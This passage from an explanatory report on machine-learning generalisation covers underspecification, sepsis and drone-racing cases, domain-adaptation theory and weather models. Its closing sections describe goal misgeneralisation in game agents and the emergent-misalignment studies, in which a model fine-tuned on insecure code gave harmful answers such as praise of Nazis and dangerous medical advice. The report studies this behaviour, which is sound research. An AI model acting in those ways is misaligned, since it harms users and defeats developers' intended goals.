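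Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day. One modeller fits a transmission rate (β) of 0.2 a day and an infectious period (D) of 10 days, and another fits β = 0.6 and D = 2. Both models match the data equally well, but the first predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 1.5 per cent. If a computer chose between them according to its random starting point, the forecast would depend on chance.

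A neural network has millions of such numbers, and training starts them at random values. These values and the order of the training examples are set by a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The Google team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the seed. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary by two members of the team, reports that the fifty models had practically the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. The team then ran stress tests, which check how a model behaves when conditions change in a chosen way. Here the images were blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between models by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test.

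The team found similar variation in models closer to practical use. The seed affected how well models for detecting eye disease worked on images from a type of camera not used in training, and how well models for skin conditions worked on different skin types. It also affected how much a model for predicting kidney injury relied on the hospital's routines instead of the patient's physiology. Models pretrained on 300 million images still diverged when the team changed only the seed for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

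More recent work has found the same effect. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small language-model networks many times on artificial tasks and tested them on longer sequences than those in training. Some runs succeeded and others failed, although only the random seed differed.

In a safety case, evidence about one model may not apply to the next, even if the developer trains both with the same code and data. D'Amour and Heller recommend writing stress tests for each application and using them to choose and improve models. This works well for changes that someone has thought of, such as a new camera, but the tests don't show how the chosen model will behave under a change they don't include.

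### The agent that ran past the coin

In the X-ray and ResNet experiments, models gave worse answers under new conditions. A system that takes actions can also fail by skilfully carrying out the wrong task. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward.

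One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The computer generates each level, so the agent has to learn to deal with new layouts. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to complete levels it had never seen.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every level, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward. Its inductive bias led it to favour the end of the level.

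Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them for something other than what its designers intended. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting them long after it had enough.

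The safety concern depends only on an agent's behaviour, so it applies even if an agent in a simple game has no goals and only a habit of running to the right, which would produce the same behaviour. A tester will reject an agent that falls into the first pit, but one that moves competently towards the wrong place appears to work until someone checks where it ends up. A more skilled agent can also get further in the wrong direction.

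The CoinRun agent missed the coin much less often when even a few per cent of the training levels placed it somewhere else. However, this fix requires designers to know which levels to add, or to have a method that finds them. Suppose the two goals call for different behaviour in only one level in 10,000. An agent that always runs right and scores 1 on every other level has an average score of 0.9999, so correcting its behaviour would barely raise the score that ordinary training optimises.

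Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training that looks for the agent's worst levels instead. They measured regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. The rare level in this example has a regret of 1, the largest possible, so a method that seeks out high regret will keep returning to it. They proved that an agent that minimises its largest regret cannot misgeneralise in this way. In simple grid-based games, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour. The guarantee covers only levels that the game's generator can produce, so it helps most where designers can already describe the range of conditions.

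### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, an electronic health records company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, not a neural network. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

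Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it would have raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

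The missed cases are an example of silent failure, since a low score looks the same whether the patient is healthy or septic. The false alarms were visible, but staff who see seven for every real case have reason to stop paying attention to the alerts.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may not come mainly from differences between hospitals. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis had begun, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, counted only predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, and performance fell to roughly chance. This suggests that the model partly detected the doctors' own suspicions, for example from the tests and drugs they ordered. This shortcut would work in any hospital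 but wouldn't tell the doctors anything new.

The case is weaker evidence about the effects of moving a model to a new location than people often assume, but it is strong evidence that a developer's headline score can be a poor guide to how useful a model is in practice. According to the health-news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

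### The drone and the altered track

The drone that beat the Swiss champion came from a laboratory at the University of Zurich. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, held in June 2022 against three professional pilots, two of them world champions. The pilots had a week to practise on the track. The drone's controller, a small neural network, had trained for ten minutes in simulation, and it flew faster laps than any of the pilots. It had the advantage of a motion-capture system in the hall that tracked its position almost perfectly, and it reacted faster than a person can.

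The National Academies report that the human champions won easily on a slightly altered track, but they cite no source for that second contest, and Song and colleagues do not report one. Other evidence makes the account believable. The same laboratory built Swift, a drone that used only its own camera and sensors and won 15 of 25 races against the champions. Michigan Public's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023) reports that Swift worked only on the course and in the surroundings it had trained for. If a rival bumped it, a team member said, it had "no idea how to handle this" and crashed.

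In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) investigated why controllers of this kind fail. They took one that had learned a figure-of-eight track and added a gate exactly on its usual path, so that it did not need to change course. The drone passed through the extra gate, became unstable and crashed. Another controller, trained on a track that began with a right turn, turned right on a new track where that was the wrong way. The researchers conclude that each controller had in effect memorised one flight.

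The same group has since made considerable progress. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a controller on tracks that a second program kept adjusting to a suitable difficulty. The controller could then fly several tracks it had never seen. Green and colleagues trained theirs on many tracks at once and replaced each track when the controller stopped improving on it. In simulation, it completed 69.8 per cent of unseen tracks, compared with 2.4 per cent for the 2024 method and none for controllers trained on a single track. It was about 15 per cent slower than controllers dedicated to one track. It also flew a real drone through all four human-designed tracks that the team tested.

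Supporters of learned generalisation can fairly claim this as a success for varied training. It shows that the 2022 failure came from narrow training, not from learning itself. A safety engineer would point out that the controller did not complete 30 per cent of the tracks, in a sport where one crash often destroys the drone. Green and colleagues have not tested it on new kinds of track, moving gates or new obstacles. They recommend provably safe backup controllers for any use where people could get hurt.

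Autonomous drones have both won and lost recent races against people. In 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat the human world champion, and the European Space Agency reports that the team adjusted the drone's neural network between runs. In January 2026 the world champion Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, by five races to four. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the drone clipped a gate in the last race and could not recover. TII's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* quotes an explanation that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that a nearby drone can disturb the sensors. Drones can therefore compete with champions in organised races, but they still recover poorly from disturbances.

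### Validating a clinical model in its own hospital

The Delft team could adjust its network, so it did not need one that could win on every track. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument about medicine in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*. They object to the demand that a clinical model work in hospitals everywhere, which many journals impose by requiring tests on patients from elsewhere.

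Futoma and colleagues imagine a model that predicts which patients in hospital A will catch a contagious infection. A study there shows that the model helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts it and gets poor results, because hospital A has a policy controlling antibiotic use and hospital B does not. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using the model. They add that a model that has to work everywhere often performs worse in each place, because it has to ignore useful information in local treatment habits.

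In exchange, they ask for evidence that the model keeps working over time in the hospital that uses it. Staff should understand when and why it works, and monitor it closely as patients and treatments change. If hospital A dropped its antibiotics policy, for example, it would need to update the model. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Alexey Youssef and colleagues developed this idea into an explicit proposal that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards.

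This reply supports the use of learned systems, since a model can be valuable without generalising broadly, and a failure in Indiana is no reason to switch it off in New York. It also supports safety engineers' caution, because good results in one place are not evidence about another, or even about the same place next year. The proposal relies on generalisation only over short periods and under familiar conditions, and requires repeated checks even then.

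Local tests can still miss a shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, partly because the two departments used different makes of scanner. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1 per cent) than among emergency patients (32.8 per cent). A model that relied on the make of scanner to predict pneumonia would pass every local test until the hospital bought new machines.

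A model can also score well because of the care that patients already receive. Futoma and colleagues cite a study in which patients with both pneumonia and asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that rates them as low-risk fits the hospital's records. If doctors then used it to decide who needed intensive care, they would withhold the treatment that had kept such patients alive. Futoma and colleagues therefore want hospitals to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons, which an accuracy score does not measure.

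Small hospitals may also have too few cases to test a model properly. The Indiana test had 39 cases of pneumonia among 3,807 X-rays, so the test could only narrow the pooled model's AUC to between about 0.75 and 0.89. A hospital with similar numbers could not tell a mediocre model from a good one, and might need years of data to notice a decline.

Repeated local validation also requires a fixed place of use and a record of outcomes. Hospitals usually have both, but a company that sells household robots does not, because each new customer's home is a new setting where the robot has not been validated.

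## Whether accuracy under new conditions can be predicted

A company that cannot test its robot in every customer's home could still manage the risk if it could forecast how often the robot will fail there. Structural engineers calculate a beam's strength from measurements and add a margin, so they don't have to load it to breaking point in the finished building. If developers could forecast error under distribution shift as reliably, they would only have to compare the forecast with the error they can tolerate, and there would be much less reason to treat generalisation as a hazard. Researchers have tried to derive such forecasts from theory and from the measured behaviour of many models. Both kinds of forecast concern accuracy. Predicting changes in a language model's propensities, such as a tendency to flatter users, is a separate problem.

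### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers that choose between two answers. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in deployment, then for every classifier h in a family H,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The developer can estimate R_P(h), the error under familiar conditions, from an ordinary test set. The divergence d(P, Q) depends on how often classifiers in the family disagree with each other:

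d(P, Q) = 2 · max | P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′) |, over all pairs h, h′ in H

Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of inputs, and that fraction can differ between training and deployment. The divergence is twice the largest such difference across all pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Estimating it requires inputs from both conditions but no correct labels. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, meaning the lowest sum of error rates under P and Q that any single classifier in the family achieves.

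The proof compares h with that best joint model, h*. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in deployment than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 2 per cent in training conditions, the divergence is 0.3 and the best joint model has a combined error of 1 per cent. The bound adds half the divergence to the two errors, giving 2 + 15 + 1 = 18 per cent. The true error in deployment might be 2 per cent or 18 per cent, so an engineer who needs it below 5 per cent cannot tell from the bound whether the classifier is good enough. To guarantee 5 per cent, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.04, which means that the rate at which any two classifiers in the family disagree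 could change by no more than 2 percentage points between training and deployment. The bound is loose because it uses the pair whose disagreement changes most, even if neither classifier resembles the one in use.

Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one kind of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. They estimated the divergence by training another classifier to tell reviews of that product from reviews of clothing. For books and for DVDs, the divergence alone was well above one half, so the guaranteed limit on the error rate was higher than the error rate of random guessing. They also left out a correction for estimating the divergence from a sample. For their classifiers, which used counts of 1,600 words and word pairs, that correction shrinks to one percentage point only with more than ten billion unlabelled reviews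 of each kind, and they had about 5,000. Training on products with a larger estimated divergence from clothing did lead to more errors on clothing, as the theory predicted.

Measuring λ requires correct answers from deployment, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews, because what counts as praise does not depend on the product. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a version of the bound that replaces λ with the error that the correct rule from one setting would make in the other, which is just as hard to observe.

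Developers sometimes try to reduce the divergence by training a network so that its internal features look the same in both settings. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that this may not be enough when no model does well in both, and Zhao adds that it can raise λ. Arjovsky gives the example of a change in the proportion of pictures that show cows. Suppose half the training pictures show cows and nine-tenths of the deployment pictures do. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them answers "cow" equally often in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 per cent. The bound is therefore at least 40 per cent, even though the divergence is zero.

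A modest labelled sample from the new conditions usually gives a tighter estimate of the error rate than the bound does. If a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, its error rate under those conditions is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 5 per cent. But the sample has to be collected under the new conditions first, which a forecast was meant to make unnecessary.

### Reweighting by density ratios

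An engineer who knows how the mix of inputs will change can do better than a worst-case bound. If the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift), the error in deployment is a weighted average over the training distribution:

R_Q(h) = E_P[ w(X) · L(h(X), Y) ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the input x in training and in deployment. An input that is eight times as common in deployment as in training counts eight times as much.

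If a pedestrian detector has an error rate of 1 per cent in clear weather and 10 per cent in snow, and snow makes up 5 per cent of the test images, its average error is 1.45 per cent. For a city that expects snow in 40 per cent of its images, each snowy test image gets a weight of 8 and each clear one a weight of about 0.63, which raises the forecast error to 4.6 per cent. This forecast requires no new labels. Supporters would like to manage generalisation this way in every case.

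The method cannot work if the test set contains no snowy images, because the density ratio is then infinite, and it becomes unreliable when they are rare. After reweighting, a test set of 10,000 images with 500 snowy ones gives about as much information as 2,800 equally weighted images. With only 10 snowy images, the figure drops to about 62, because those 10 carry so much of the weight.

The ratio is also hard to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions. Suppose a system takes 1,000 independent measurements, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and the average of each shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each shift is too small to notice, but their effects multiply, making the weights so uneven that 22,000 examples carry roughly as much information as one. Zhao remarks that estimating the ratio in high dimension is itself an out-of-distribution problem. If the right answers have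 changed along with the inputs, even perfect weights give the wrong forecast.

Engineers can sometimes use a limit on the weights instead of their exact values. If no input is more than three times as common in deployment as in training, and the right answers are unchanged, an error rate of 2 per cent can rise to at most 6 per cent. This is much tighter than the 18 per cent limit above, but someone has to justify the factor of three. Arjovsky reports that, for limits of this general type, Weihua Hu and colleagues (2018) found that the model with the lowest error in training conditions also has the lowest worst-case error, provided every mistake counts equally. An adversary who can shift probability towards a model's mistakes can do more damage the more mistakes there are, regardless of which mistakes they are. Planning for such a shift therefore gives no reason to choose a different model.

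### Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

In tests of real models, accuracy under new conditions has been more predictable than these theories guarantee. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

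John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in many other settings, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. They plotted each model's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in new ones. After they rescaled both axes, the points fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + b

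Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where a percentage point is harder to gain. The same line fitted models with different network designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training.

Suppose one model scores 80 per cent in familiar conditions and 60 per cent in new ones, and another scores 90 and 75 per cent. If these accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which converts each percentage to the matching point on a standard normal distribution, the line through the two models has a slope of about 0.96 and an intercept of about −0.55. A third model that scores 95 per cent in familiar conditions should score about 85 per cent in the new ones. A company that regularly replaces its model could use such a line to forecast the next version's accuracy in the new conditions.

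The line has to be fitted separately for each change of conditions. The slope and intercept fitted for new camera locations, for example, are of little use in predicting the effect of fog. The method can predict a new model's accuracy under a known shift, but safety engineers more often need to predict how accurate an existing model will be under a shift that hasn't been measured.

The training data matter too. CLIP, the image model that Radford and colleagues trained on captioned web pictures, lies well above the line for models trained on ImageNet. It closed up to 75 per cent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. An engineer who used the ImageNet line to predict CLIP's accuracy under shift would therefore have predicted too low a figure.

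Underspecification also limits such forecasts. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen (2020) fine-tuned one language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. They also tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on cases like this ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

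### When the relation reverses

Miller and colleagues reported weaker correlations for some artificially damaged images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Damien Teney and colleagues trained deliberately varied sets of models and found cases where higher accuracy in familiar conditions went with lower accuracy in new ones. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

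Shortcuts can cause such a reversal, as in the chest X-ray models that relied on which hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Amartya Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) showed that noise in the training labels can have the same effect when the data also contain many irrelevant features. A model that fits the noise comes to depend on those features, which makes it less accurate when conditions change. Larger datasets did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

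Two studies from 2025 examine why benchmarks rarely show this. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks do not change the shortcuts in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. A straight-line relationship between accuracy under the original and new conditions on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless elsewhere.

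In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and other colleagues searched standard benchmarks for groups of images on which the relation reverses, and found that these groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set. A small example shows how an average over the whole test set can hide them.

| | Familiar conditions | New images, group 1 (60%) | New images, group 2 (40%) | All new images |
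|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Newer model | 90% | 85% | 50% | 71% |

The newer model is better on average but worse on two-fifths of the new images. If group 2 contains the pedestrians at night, average accuracy is the wrong number to forecast. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) argues that the people who operate a system, such as doctors, should choose between average and worst-case performance. It proposes models that let operators set this preference at deployment, since developers may not know it during training.

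Because the search used labels to find the groups, it is more useful for showing that an average hides failures than for predicting which group will fail next. It still weakens the argument that a rising benchmark score makes a system safer everywhere.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Fitting the line requires correct answers for inputs from the new conditions, and these are often expensive to collect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Christina Baek and colleagues, 2022) showed that the line can be estimated without them, using how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer on unlabelled inputs. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

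A developer can therefore train several networks, measure how often each pair agrees in familiar and in new conditions, and fit the line to those figures. Suppose one pair agrees on 80 per cent of familiar inputs and 60 per cent of new ones, and another pair on 90 and 75 per cent. These figures give the same line as before, so a network that is 95 per cent accurate in familiar conditions should be about 85 per cent accurate in the new ones. The forecasts were better than those of earlier methods, even for some shifts where accuracy did not follow a line well. The pattern appeared only with neural networks, and nobody has fully explained it.

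Developers usually fine-tune large pretrained models only lightly, so copies of the same model may be too similar for their disagreements to help predict accuracy. Rahul Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tried several ways of making the copies differ. Starting each copy with a different random final layer worked reliably for both images and text, while changing the order or selection of the training examples did not. Combining models pretrained on different data could also work.

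Networks can also agree because they make the same mistake. If several detectors all labelled scooter riders as pedestrians, their perfect agreement would suggest nothing was wrong. The method allows for shared mistakes if they are equally common in the old and new conditions, but not if the new conditions make them more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models came from different companies. Agreement may therefore become a less useful guide to accuracy as models improve.

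In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Saurabh Garg and colleagues (2022) proposed a different estimate, based on how often a model's confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on familiar data. They also proved that, without assumptions about the shift, finding a model's accuracy from unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible model. This limit applies to all such methods, so an estimate from agreement or confidence can be right for many shifts in a row and then fail, with nothing in the unlabelled data to show it.

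### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Benchmarks mix many kinds of change. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated one in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A grey swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers asked whether a weather model trained only on weaker storms can forecast a very strong one.

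The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast for several days. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1979 to 2015. Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5 by sustained wind speed, which is at least 178 km/h in Category 3 and 252 km/h in Category 5. The researchers trained separate versions of the network after removing Category 3 to 5 storms in all or part of the world from the training data, then tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

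| Category 3–5 storms removed from training | Accuracy on global weather | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reference | Reference |
| Everywhere | Similar | Not accurate |
| North Atlantic only | Similar | Some skill in the North Atlantic |
| Western Pacific only | Similar | Some skill in the Western Pacific |

The version trained without strong storms did not extrapolate from weak ones. Sun told the University of Chicago's news service that it forecast a storm each time, but never more than a Category 2 hurricane. Such underestimates are dangerous because a city that expects a moderate storm may not evacuate. The usual accuracy score did not reveal this failure, because it is an average over global weather, on which all versions did about equally well.

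The other versions support the opposite view. A network trained without any strong North Atlantic storms could still forecast them with some skill after learning from strong storms in other oceans. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have inferred the region from its inputs and learned a separate rule for each one. The finding resembles the robot results, where a machine succeeded at a new task by recombining skills from other settings. A forecaster in a region with no record of strong cyclones has some reason to trust such a model if its training data contain similar storms from elsewhere.

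The experiment used one network design, although Sun and colleagues expect the findings to apply to others that learn in a similar way. It also created the gap artificially, by leaving strong storms out of the training data, whereas forecasters train these models on all the strong storms on record. But the forecasters' models would face the same gap with a storm stronger than any on record, because their training data would contain no example from any ocean.

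Later studies tested other models on real events, but did not remove storms from the training data. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 with twice the highest rainfall for that region in the training data. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast it accurately eight days ahead. FuXi, a Chinese model, forecast the storm but underestimated the rain. The researchers attribute GraphCast's success to training on similar or stronger storms in other regions, and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker ones. Both findings agree with the cyclone result.

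Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with the leading European forecasting model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The learned models often do better on standard tests, but the physical model had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models underestimated record-breaking heat, and the underestimate grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

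These results allow a rough forecast of where such a model will fail. It should handle an extreme that is new to a region but underestimate one that is new to the whole dataset. This forecast depends on judging which past events count as similar. The results also leave open whether the network failed to learn something it could have learned from the weaker storms, or whether those storms contained too little information.

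### A baseline for what the data could teach

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe an ideal predictor and suggest it as a baseline for real systems, including under distribution shift. If a real system fails where the ideal predictor would have succeeded with the same data, the learning algorithm is at fault. If the ideal predictor would have failed too, the data were insufficient.

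The ideal predictor is a form of Solomonoff induction. It combines the predictions of all possible computer programs, halving a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. As data arrive, programs that predicted badly lose weight. Predictions are scored by log loss, which is 1 bit if the prediction gave probability ½ to what then happened and 10 bits if it gave 1/1,024. Because a program of 1,000 bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the combination's total loss can never exceed that program's by more than about 1,000 bits, however long the data run.

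As with the sine and the parabola, what counts as short depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the predictor access to a store of background information, q, which might hold a copy of the web. A program is then short if it can point to something in the store, in the way that the words "text of *Hamlet*" are enough for someone with a library. Their main theorem compares the ideal predictor M with any rival p on data x:

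Loss(M, x) − Loss(p, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant

The term I(p : x | q) measures the information about the data that the rival contains and the store does not. A rival can do much better than the store only if someone has, in effect, built part of the answer into it. The theorem makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it still holds when the distribution changes, unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

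This limit applies only to the total loss, however, which can hide a cluster of serious errors. A disadvantage of 100 bits is negligible when spread over a million predictions. But the same 100 bits could come from ten predictions that each gave a probability of about one in a thousand to what then happened, and all ten could concern Category 5 storms.

Whether FourCastNet's failure counts against its method of learning also depends on what the store q contains. If q contains the code of a physical weather model, a short program can run that code, and the ideal predictor will do nearly as well as the model over the whole record. The failure would then count against the method, which did not use that knowledge. If q contains only the weather record without strong storms, the answer is much less clear.

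The largest obstacle is that no computer can calculate the ideal predictor's forecasts. Researchers can only approximate the predictor by finding better programs, and they cannot tell when they have found the best one. In practice, the test is conclusive only when another algorithm succeeds with the same information, which proves that the information was sufficient and the original algorithm was at fault. If every other algorithm fails, the data may be insufficient, or nobody may have found the right program yet. Ebtekar and colleagues cite early work that trains neural networks to approximate the ideal predictor on artificial data, and leave its application to out-of-distribution problems for the future.

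## Whether trained behaviour carries over as intended in language models

A language model, a system that learns to continue text, can give accurate answers and still have tendencies its developer did not want, such as helping people plan revenge. Developers train the tendencies they want on a finite set of conversations, so they depend on the trained behaviour carrying over as intended to requests unlike any in that set.

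### Instructions nobody trained on

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. At this stage it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. The examples cover a tiny fraction of what people ask, so the method works only if the model also learns to follow instructions that the examples don't cover.

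Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested whether training on instructions carries over to new types of task in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote more than 60 language datasets as instructions, grouped them by type of task, and left each group out of training when testing on it. Their fine-tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at new tasks after the same training, so the benefit depended on size.

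Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar result in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses to about 13,000 prompts, then trained it further on people's rankings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Over 96 per cent of this training data was in English, but the models could often follow instructions in other languages, though they sometimes replied in English. Like the robots that recombined familiar skills, the models were probably combining languages learned in pretraining with a habit of following instructions learned in fine-tuning.

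Following instructions is the strongest case for relying on trained behaviour to carry over, because a modest amount of training made models usefully follow instructions far beyond the training examples. But the behaviour carried over further than the developers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues note that their models mostly followed harmful instructions too.

### Rules and judgement in Claude's constitution

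Anthropic mostly does not use lists of rules to control how trained behaviour carries over in its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training and which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, explains why. Askell and colleagues grant that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to identify. But they argue that rules cannot anticipate every situation and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose.

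They expect judgement combined with a few well-understood rules to generalise better than rules "imposed as unexplained constraints". They give the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not help the person. Claude might learn the broader lesson that it "cares more about covering [itself] than meeting the needs of the person". That trait could then affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

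Askell and colleagues present this as their current understanding, and the example describes a risk, not an experiment. They also keep some absolute prohibitions. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says these suit especially high-stakes cases because fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test. A safety engineer would agree with that reasoning and might apply it to more cases.

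There is some evidence that training models on a constitution works. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models, which were trained on it, broke the rules much less often than older ones. However, newer models usually differ from older ones in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the constitution's effect. The researchers also had to turn the constitution into rules before they could measure compliance, which illustrates that rules are easier to test.

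### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a response. The code in every response had a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about.

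Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which here means malicious or harmful, while the original model gave no such answers. The *Nature* version reports rates as high as 50 per cent. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the questions left room for harmful answers. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

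Two control experiments helped to identify the cause. Training on secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned, and neither did training on insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for an innocent purpose, such as a computer security class. Since the insecure code was the same as in the original experiment, the difference had to come from the context, which changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

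Later work cast doubt on this control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1, a newer model, on the educational examples. It too passed the standard test, but it gave a significant number of misaligned answers when the questions mentioned an educational purpose. The stated educational purpose in the training data had confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled that data.

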